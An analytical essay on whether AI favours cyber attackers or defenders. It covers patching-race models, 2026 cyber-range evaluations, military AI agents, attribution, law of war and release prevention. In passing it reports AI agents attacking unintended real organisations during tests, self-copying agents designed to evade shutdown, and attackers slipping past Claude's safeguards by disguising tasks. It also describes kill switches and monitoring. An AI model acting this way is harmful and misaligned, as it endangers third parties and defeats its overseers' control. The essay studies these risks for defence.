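One forgotten password could decide a contest between AI agents, but whether AI helps attackers more in general depends on costs across millions of computers. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it for land war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio is better for the defender.

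Attacks can become more common even if the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's cost stays the same. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on security, and breaking in would cost an attacker $300,000, a ratio of 3. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $60,000, the ratio falls to 0.6. If AI also lets the company buy the same protection for $20,000, the ratio returns to 3, but many more people can afford the attack. The company has to spend some of its savings on extra protection to be as safe as before.

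Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the target. A browser maker with a full-time security team can send users an update within days, while the owner of an old webcam may have no update to install. The balance also changes over time, and may favour attackers until users patch the flaws that a new model finds.

The answer also depends on who can use the best models. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. During that gap, the companies that own the strongest models can choose which defenders get them first. The institute cautioned that open-weight models might not match the biggest recent jumps as quickly.

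### Why more investment may help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple model of attacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growing investment helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. Their model of ground invasions showed the same pattern.

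A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw independently with probability *p*. The defender patches everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws it has found and the defender has missed. On average there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these. When each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, and the attacker has 9 to use. At 50 per cent it has 25. At 90 per cent the defender has patched most of what the attacker finds, so the attacker again has 9.

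AI raises *p* for both sides, which should eventually favour the defender. But this assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share *f* of them in time, the attacker has 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*) flaws to use:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 50 |
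| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 99 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, better searching keeps helping the attacker, however much it improves. Even the best result in the table leaves defenders at risk, because one flaw may be enough to break in. With an average of one usable flaw, the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of having at least one.

The number of flaws isn't fixed either, since programmers keep writing new code. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists the supply of flaws and AI's ability to find the subtle ones among the unknowns that will decide which side gains. The essay also notes an advantage the calculation leaves out, which is that when one defending system discovers a flaw, it can share the discovery with everyone who uses the software.

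### The gap between a patch and its installation

Releasing a patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and it can help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Suppose a patch takes 30 days to reach most machines, and attackers need 5 days to build a working exploit. Most machines are then exposed from day 5 to day 30, or for 25 days. AI could shorten either number:

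| Exploit ready after | Patch on most machines after | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 30 days | 25 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |
| 5 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 6 days | 5 days |

In this example, faster exploits can add at most 5 days to the exposed period, because attackers already need so little time, while faster installation could remove all 25 days. If both sides become five times faster, as in the last row, the exposed period also shrinks to a fifth. Defenders therefore have more to gain from speed, provided they can install patches faster as well as write them faster.

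In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled the race between exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. They estimated that if AI could write both exploits and patches instantly, 30 per cent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without the technology, because people would still install the patches slowly.

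Installing patches five times faster would do much more good. According to CSET's one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, it would lower the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 per cent and cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent". The number of computers cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the summary presumably means that it would fall to a fifth. The model dates from before AI agents could do much hacking, but the figures from 2026 support its main conclusion.

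### What attackers have gained

Attackers were getting faster before AI could help them much. Mandiant found in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. Claude Mythos produced an exploit for a patched Windows flaw in half an hour, which suggests that AI can shorten this time further, though attackers would still have to turn such a demonstration into a reliable attack.

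The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested how well newer models can carry out a whole attack. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. It also followed many standard defensive practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

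OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts, without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

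The newer model was also cheaper. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline refers to its fastest attempt. At $168 each, attacking 1,000 such networks would cost $168,000, which is within the budget Halstead and Righetti give for a criminal gang.

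The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so its results don't show what someone could do with the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after an initial break-in. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it and responding.

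The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways to break in. The institute therefore has good reason to call the result a major advance in ability, but the test cannot show how often defenders would catch such an attack. In the cyber range contests between agents, a defender that knew its network sometimes kept the attacker out completely, though the attacker was an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

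The models still fail at many attacks on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware and use them to reach a set goal. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

Real attacks have increased more slowly than these abilities. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the lower cost of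 attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses that attackers used were new, so AI has so far mostly let them exploit known weaknesses faster and in more places.

### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws before attackers exploit them. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The average task cost about $152, so money was not much of an obstacle even then.

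Newer models have found far more vulnerabilities in widely used products. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped identify 271 in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude Opus model had found 22, including 14 of high severity. The article notes that the severity of the 271 was not public, so the totals don't show how much safer the browser became.

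Anthropic's Glasswing programme uses this ability on a larger scale. It gives selected organisations access to Mythos models so that they can look for flaws in important software while only a few companies have the strongest models and before attackers have comparable tools.

Large software makers are already fixing flaws at a record rate. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in the same month. These fixes help defenders once users install them. But attackers can study the changes to learn about the flaws, so any customer who delays the update is at greater risk than before.

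### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Smaller software projects have not kept up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without the ledger showing it, and they have had little time to patch those reported recently. But even if the true number of fixes were five times higher, most of the flaws would still be open.

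The systems in DARPA's contest patched about eight planted flaws for every ten they found. They could test repairs automatically and make them without anyone's permission. Outside a contest, a maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write or approve a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and publish a new version. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and an AI system can send them reports faster than they can read them.

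Businesses also face a similar delay when they install security fixes. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can" (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, but a defender often cannot tell whether a change has made the network safer. Because a bad change can also disrupt live systems, someone has to assess each one and take responsibility for it.

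This convincingly explains why AI speeds up repairs less than attacks, but it applies much less to finding flaws. A defender can test a copy of a program without endangering anything, and learns as much from a crash as an attacker would. So it makes sense that AI has helped defenders most with finding flaws, where mistakes do little harm. Chismon also recommends starting with low-risk tasks and judging each automated action partly by how far its effects would reach and whether someone could undo it.

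The backlog would matter less if defenders knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, because they could ignore nearly all the others. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which amounts to about 1,400 flaws in 2026.

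The steady percentage offers limited reassurance. If the total number of flaws doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too. The percentage is also low partly because exploits used to take so much work that attackers concentrated on popular software, where the effort was worthwhile. AI reduces the work needed to exploit obscure programs, so past attacks may become a poor guide to which flaws can be patched later. The percentage shows no sign of this yet.

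### Should defenders get hacking agents first?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should build strong attacking agents before criminals do. It notes that safeguards such as refusals and filtered training data do not stop someone who controls an open-weight model. Ordinary scanning finds flaws, but defenders also need an agent that tries to exploit them to learn whether an attacker could.

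Under the proposal's restrictions, developers would test each version of an attacking agent and decide where it may run based on its abilities. They would run it only inside isolated copies of real systems and record all its actions. They would then use what it learned to train separate agents to detect and repair flaws, and only those agents would leave the test environment.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that unreliability needn't stop attackers from using AI agents, because criminals adopt imperfect tools once they are cheap enough. The attacks of 2026 support this. Zhuo and colleagues also address the objection that AI progress may stall, which looked unlikely when they wrote in February and looks even less likely now. They see more merit in the concern that an expert hacking agent might reach the wrong people, and propose strict access controls because they don't expect a model's own training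 to prevent misuse.

The isolation of test networks has already failed several times, including when Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests. The setup mistake in Zero Energy did not let anything out, but it shows that specialists still misconfigure these networks. Such a mistake would be more dangerous with an agent trained to attack as well as possible.

Another criticism is that better attacking agents would find more flaws when the shortage is in fixing them. Glasswing has produced thousands of findings that nobody is known to have fixed. Zhuo and colleagues want the results turned into patches and tests, but a patch written by an agent still needs a maintainer to accept it and users to install it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* also describes repair as lagging behind discovery, and calls the practice of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks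 and months fundamentally broken.

Yet Bianco (2026), writing for the security company Cisco Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models slow down defenders responding to an attack, while their opponents work without such limits. AI companies already try to avoid this by giving approved users more freedom. OpenAI, for instance, offers a vetted group a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals through its Daybreak programme and monitors how they use it.

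Giving defenders early access seems worthwhile, because attackers will get similar models anyway. But the head start will last only four to seven months if open-weight models follow in that time, and it will do little good if defenders use it to collect more reports of flaws. Paying maintainers to review and release fixes, and making updates safe enough to install automatically, would probably help more than getting better at finding flaws. This fits Lohn and Jackson's model, in which faster installation brought the larger benefit. However, most organisations with early access are already well defended, and many others will receive only the patches.

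### Who loses under either view

In both the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, people who run outdated software or update slowly are in most danger. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will favour defence in the long run because it will greatly improve software security. But it also predicts that slow updates and outdated systems will leave people "acutely vulnerable for a while". People who run current software and install updates quickly benefit first.

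*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. This may have been a reasonable risk when skilled attackers had better targets, but it becomes a bad one when AI makes small firms worth attacking. An AI worm running on stolen computing power would add victims at almost no cost to its operator. Even catching up with today's well-run companies may not be enough, because exploits will arrive sooner than they do now.

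Hospitals and factories can leave software unpatched even when their staff are competent. They may run a machine for twenty years on an operating system whose maker supported it for ten, and an untested update could stop the machine from working. Waiting to update was often the safer choice. It becomes more dangerous as exploits get easier to develop, while the risk of a bad update stays the same.

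The owners of cheap routers, cameras and television boxes are worse off, since many of these devices will never receive another patch. In the calculation based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, those devices belong in the column where defenders fix nothing, so every improvement in finding flaws helps only the attacker. The owner may not notice a break-in if the device keeps working and the attacker uses it against someone else. Better defensive AI can't repair a device that accepts no updates, so the owner has to replace it, disconnect it or put it behind something that can block the attack.

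## Could this become an arms race between states?

Governments can treat badly protected devices as a weakness to repair at home or as easy targets abroad. If one government builds AI agents to attack another country's outdated hospital machines and routers, its rivals may build their own. This would be an arms race if each side built agents because the other did, and neither ended up safer. Governments that buy AI agents only because the technology has improved are competing, but they aren't in an arms race, because they would buy the agents whatever their rivals did.

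The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described the first half of this test with equations. In a simplified version, each of two countries spends an amount *g* for its own reasons, plus *k* dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If *k* is below one, each country's spending settles at *g*/(1 − *k*). If *g* is $100 million, each country ends up spending $100 million when neither reacts to the other (*k* = 0), $200 million when *k* is 0.5 and $1 billion when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is one or more, spending keeps growing. A rising budget alone doesn't prove a race, because the country may be spending more for its own reasons (*g*) rather than reacting more strongly to its rival (*k*).

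The second half of the test depends on what the countries build. Faster patching makes a country safer without threatening anyone, so a race to patch would be welcome. But to exploit a flaw in widely used software, a country has to keep it secret, which leaves its own computers exposed. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years, and the worms that North Korea and Russia later built with it damaged American companies.

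### What governments are known to be building

The best-documented programmes are American. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in the 2026 budget year and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command says it needs AI to identify and answer threats faster than people can alone. The work is not well organised, and one official told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" version.

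Some military work on AI agents is meant for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that the Army's cyber command sent to possible contractors for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The command is seeking agents that find their own way through an enemy's networks and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely, or deleting them. The programme is at an early stage, and the documents do not show that the Army has used such an agent.

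David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that the plan was incredibly dangerous because AI systems had already attacked targets their operators never intended. Krueger is not neutral, since he runs a group that wants to halt AI development, but such incidents have happened. For example, Claude attacked real organisations during Anthropic's tests.

The Army is also planning for defence. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that one of the Army's task forces has mapped out an entire network protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the Army's cyber commander, said that the Army still let only people take responsibility for any risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. But the news site Breaking Defense reports that Eubank's main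 lesson from an Army exercise was the need to decide how much risk to accept from agents. If attacks come too fast for people to respond, the military may let agents make decisions that only people make now.

The clearest sign that the Army is reacting to its rivals is a planning exercise. The Army asked 14 companies how they would respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The answers led to a project to build rapid defences, including agents that can respond to an intrusion on their own. In Richardson's terms, *k* is above zero, although the Army was reacting to an imagined attack and its response was defensive.

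Far less is public about China's plans. The public evidence comes mainly from operations that companies have caught, such as the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Russia's record is similar. GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding of its malware, and *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) cites Microsoft findings that a Russian military intelligence unit has used language models to research satellite communications and radar relevant to Ukraine. These cases show that both countries' spies use AI, but not that they do so because the Americans do, since spies would want a tool that saves them work in any case.

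The public record therefore supports the word "competition" better than "arms race". American planners cite what adversaries might do, but nobody outside the Chinese and Russian governments can say how much those governments are reacting to the United States. This secrecy could start a race, because each government has to guess what the others have built, and military planners tend to prepare for the worst.

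### The case that military agents threaten everyone

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that an arms race between states could end in catastrophe even without superintelligent AI. In their account, separate AI tools could carry out nearly every stage of a cyberattack by mid-2025, and the main gap was a reliable agent to plan and coordinate the whole attack. They saw this as an engineering problem that well-funded states would eventually solve.

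Dubber and Lazar argue that states would aim these agents at electricity, water and fuel, because threatening services that civilians depend on puts pressure on an enemy. An agent could also act as a "dead hand", a term from nuclear strategy for a system that retaliates automatically after an enemy has destroyed the government or cut it off. They think this would appeal especially to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would lead states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

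If a state loses control of a tank or drone, the weapon soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which limits the damage it can do. A cyber agent needs neither and can copy itself. It could also split its model among machines in several countries and keep spare pieces elsewhere, so that the remaining machines could replace any that defenders shut down. To stop the agent, defenders would have to find every copy, and they could never be certain that they had.

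Dubber and Lazar do not think a ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, inspectors cannot verify what a country has without exposing the flaws it relies on, and code spreads much more easily than nuclear material. They propose three kinds of safeguard instead:

- Governments should keep such agents away from proxy groups and avoid leaking their tools, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models or code that could help build one.
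- Researchers should develop ways to detect and disable hostile agents.
- Operators of essential services should separate their networks, keep manual controls that work without computers, and store important records offline.

Dubber and Lazar's claim about feasibility has held up well. Agents could not reliably run a whole attack when they wrote, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since done so in every attempt on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Their proposal to split a model among many machines has held up less well so far. They admit that slow connections would be a problem, and the television boxes that shared one model in Zhou and Freeman's experiment were far too slow to be useful. An agent small enough to run on one data-centre processor would avoid this problem, but it would have fewer machines to hide on.

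The argument is weakest on why states would want such a weapon. A dead hand deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it will work. To prove that an agent is waiting inside a rival's power grid, a government would have to reveal enough for the rival to find and remove it. Dubber and Lazar make the same point when explaining why inspectors could not verify a ban, but they don't apply it to deterrence. An agent that copied itself around the world would also end up on the computers of the state that released it and those of that state's allies.

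Using control of a network to cause mass death is also harder than the paper implies. Many industrial plants have mechanical safety devices, such as valves that open under pressure, which no program can override. An attacker could still cause serious harm by shutting down the electricity or water supply for weeks. The proposed safeguards would reduce that harm whether the attacker was a state, a criminal or a rogue AI, so they are worth having even if states never build a dead hand.

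### Why states may hold back

States have usually used cyber operations for spying and limited sabotage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, attributes this to practical obstacles. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Cyberattacks have also rarely forced concessions. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that they did so in only 4 per cent of disputes between rival states from 2000 to 2014, and usually alongside sanctions or military threats.

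Sulmeyer expects AI to make cyber operations much more useful to states, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. That seems right, but an agent that chooses its own methods could make the effects of an attack even harder to predict. A government that wants to disable a particular air-defence system at a set time gains little from a weapon that may attack something else first. NotPetya, malware widely attributed to Russia, hit Russian companies. Even so, the British government blamed Russian military intelligence for Bad Rabbit, self-spreading ransomware that appeared four months later.

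The risk of unpredictable effects gives states a reason not to release self-spreading agents in peacetime, though Bad Rabbit suggests that this does not always stop them. This risk does even less to rule out an arms race, because states can also compete using agents that they keep under control. A government could run a hundred targeted operations at once, each with its own agent and a person able to stop it. States are also least likely to hold back in war, when they may care less about harming bystanders, and when they fear that a rival's faster agents will win before people can respond.

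### How a private release could become a crisis between states

Suppose a hacker releases an AI worm for money, and it shuts down a power company in a rival country during a military crisis. The victim's government sees the kind of attack it would expect just before a war. The hacker's government denies involvement, as it would if it were guilty. It cannot prove its good faith by stopping the worm, because it doesn't control the worm. If that government is known to have built similar agents, its denial is even harder to believe. Military programmes can therefore make a private release more dangerous even if the military never releases anything.

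*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how American officials might handle such uncertainty. Starting in spring 2025, fifty people played the president's top national security advisers in four two-hour sessions, each with a different group. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

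The scenario began with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were still spreading, had begun to take over factories, and had no known motive.

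The players' advice in the first part depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

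The players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They favoured more aggressive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications.

The exercise was easier for the players than a real crisis would be, because they learned who or what was responsible after a week, whereas the US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the outbreak. Nobody played the Chinese government, so it is unclear from the exercise whether China would have cooperated or taken the American mobilisation as preparation for an attack. RAND chose a rogue AI as the culprit in order to study that risk, so the outcome is not evidence of how likely it is. But the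 finding about incompatible responses would apply equally with any other culprit, such as a lone hacker who released the agents on purpose.

A government can also be drawn in because it supported a model that someone else misused. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Other countries might well hold the government that backed the model partly responsible, even though it had not ordered the attacks.

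### Finding the culprit when the victims' machines do the attacking

Attribution means working out who was behind an attack. Investigators usually look at where it came from, which tools it used and whether its methods match those of a known group. An AI worm running an open-weight model would weaken all three kinds of evidence. Each attack would come from an earlier victim's computer. In Air and colleagues' chain from Canada to India, an investigator in India would have seen an attack from Finland. To find the first machine, investigators would need records from every country along the way, and some countries may not cooperate.

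The AI model used in an attack would reveal little about who was responsible, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China released a worm, and then discover that it runs on a Chinese open-weight model. If Chinese state hackers would use such a model 80 per cent of the time, and other attackers 60 per cent of the time, the discovery raises the chance only to 36 per cent. That chance is far too low to justify retaliation, though a headline about a "Chinese AI" attacking a power station might make the evidence sound conclusive.

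Investigators would also learn less from the methods, since an AI worm devises them for each target. They could still find evidence in the agent's original instructions, a payment address, or the computer its operator rented at the start. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages. But these sources take time to use, and a careful attacker could plant instructions in another country's language to mislead investigators.

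Governments can also make the opposite mistake and fail to notice that they are under attack. In *Red Kraken*, a crisis exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent playing China first disrupted the contractors that the US military relied on for transport and supplies. It then corrupted the data that their AI software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Staff could mistake the resulting delays for ordinary errors and not realize that an attack had begun. The exercise doesn't reveal China's actual plans.

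Pressure to respond quickly makes these mistakes more damaging. Suppose investigators are 70 per cent sure who is responsible after a day and 95 per cent sure after a month. A government that retaliates after a day will hit the wrong party three times in ten, compared with one in twenty if it waits a month. If its agents automatically strike back at the source of an attack, they may damage a hospital whose server the worm had hijacked. The hospital's government would then see a real attack by a foreign military, and its agents might retaliate. Such a misunderstanding can grow quickly, as it did when the three Claude agents treated one another's ordinary work as deliberate obstruction.

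Governments can avoid much of this danger by treating defence and retaliation separately. A defending agent can block an intruder on its own network in seconds without knowing who sent it. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and it rarely has to happen within seconds. The exception is an attack that appears to threaten nuclear weapons or the systems that warn of a nuclear strike, because leaders may fear losing the ability to respond if they wait.

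### Responsibility under the law of war

Lawyers use the word "attack" in two senses. The United Nations Charter allows a country to use force in self-defence after an "armed attack", and whether a cyber operation qualifies depends largely on how serious its effects are. International humanitarian law, which regulates how wars are fought, forbids attacks on civilians and civilian property. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by international lawyers, defines a cyber attack in this second sense as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

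Countries disagree about whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as an attack under the laws of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers disabling a computer network during a war to be an attack, while Israel has argued that an attack requires physical damage. The ECHOTRIBBLE documents define "neutralize" to include both temporary disabling and deletion, so the law might treat two missions by the same agent differently.

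A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they give the work to an AI agent. The position of civilians is less clear. Ukraine called for volunteer hackers two days after Russia's invasion in 2022, and the channel that coordinated them had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it causes harm in a single step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.

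Saito and colleagues argue that this test fails for autonomous agents. A volunteer who approves every step of an AI-assisted attack clearly takes part in it. But if the volunteer gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it to run, the volunteer does not cause the harm in one step, because the agent makes the later decisions. The volunteer also isn't working with other people whose actions would complete the operation. Under the test, the volunteer would therefore keep civilian protection, as a weapons factory worker does. The test covers only whether the enemy may lawfully target the volunteer, and a court could still convict the volunteer of a crime.

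One objection is that the guidance counts laying a mine as direct participation, even though the mine explodes long after the person has left. Saito and colleagues answer that a minelayer has already decided what will set off the mine, whereas an agent works out its own plan. This answer is persuasive when the instruction is as vague as "harm the enemy", but much less so when the operator tells the agent to shut down a particular power station, because the operator has then already made the most important decision.

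Saito and colleagues therefore propose looking at how much the operator had decided before the launch. They found that existing technical rules for AI do not require anyone to record this. Investigators would need the operator's original instructions, and a person who launched an open-weight agent from a private computer would have a strong reason to delete them.

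## Can release be prevented?

Investigators may never find the person who released an AI agent, so prevention matters more than it does for most crimes. Someone planning a release needs a capable model, computing power to run it, and time to prepare unnoticed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows its approach from efforts to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It calls for governments to track advanced AI chips ("compute security"), companies to protect model weights from theft ("information security"), and technical safeguards to stop customers from misusing models ("AI security"). The plan works best if dangerous models need many expensive chips and stay on their makers' servers.

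### Models that stay on a company's servers

A company that hosts its own model receives every request and can refuse it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and separate filters check both requests and responses. "Circuit breakers" interrupt a model when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some protected systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded.

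Suppose three safeguards each stop 80 per cent of harmful requests and fail independently. Only 0.8 per cent of harmful requests get past all three, but someone who can try 100 times still has a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Refusals therefore depend heavily on account bans, which in turn depend on making it hard to open another account. Real safeguards don't fail independently, because the same disguise may get a request past all of them. GTG-1002, for example, split its attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a security firm.

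Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic now blocks some activity as it happens, including ransomware development and large-scale data theft. It routes riskier tasks common to both attackers and defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted defenders continue. The company is also developing ways to recognise an agent that carries an attack from one stage to the next without human involvement. That should help against a release, though ordinary programming agents also work unattended for hours.

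Nobody outside the companies can tell how many attackers get past their safeguards, since lists of banned accounts include only the attackers the companies caught. Attackers go to some trouble to avoid the safeguards, by stealing other customers' keys or hijacking exposed models, and this is better evidence that the safeguards work. But an attacker who moves to another model may still carry out the attack.

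### Stopping a model that is already running

A provider can also interrupt an attack in progress, because an agent that uses a hosted model has to send requests to the provider's servers to get its next step. If the provider blocks those requests, the attacker's programs may remain on the victim's computers, but the model can no longer direct them.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central stop of this kind, which tracks every research job in which a model produces output and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives more detail in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the servers refuse the job's next request. The delay arises because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the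 servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers.

Thirty-five seconds is far less than the 30 to 60 minutes that each break-in and copy took in the Palisade experiments. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job, and Anthropic took months to notice one of its own models' break-ins. Control Room also covers OpenAI's research but not its customer services, which the company says it can already take offline. American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), but no such switch would stop a model that someone had downloaded.

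### Once the weights are public

Filters, monitoring and bans work only when requests pass through the company's servers. A downloaded model can run without those servers, and anyone who has the weights can train away its refusals. Deleting the original download page doesn't remove copies people already have.

With some models, an attacker doesn't need to remove the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released in July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network, according to their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was well behind the best American models. On the weakly defended range that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared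 with 28.5 for the leading models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

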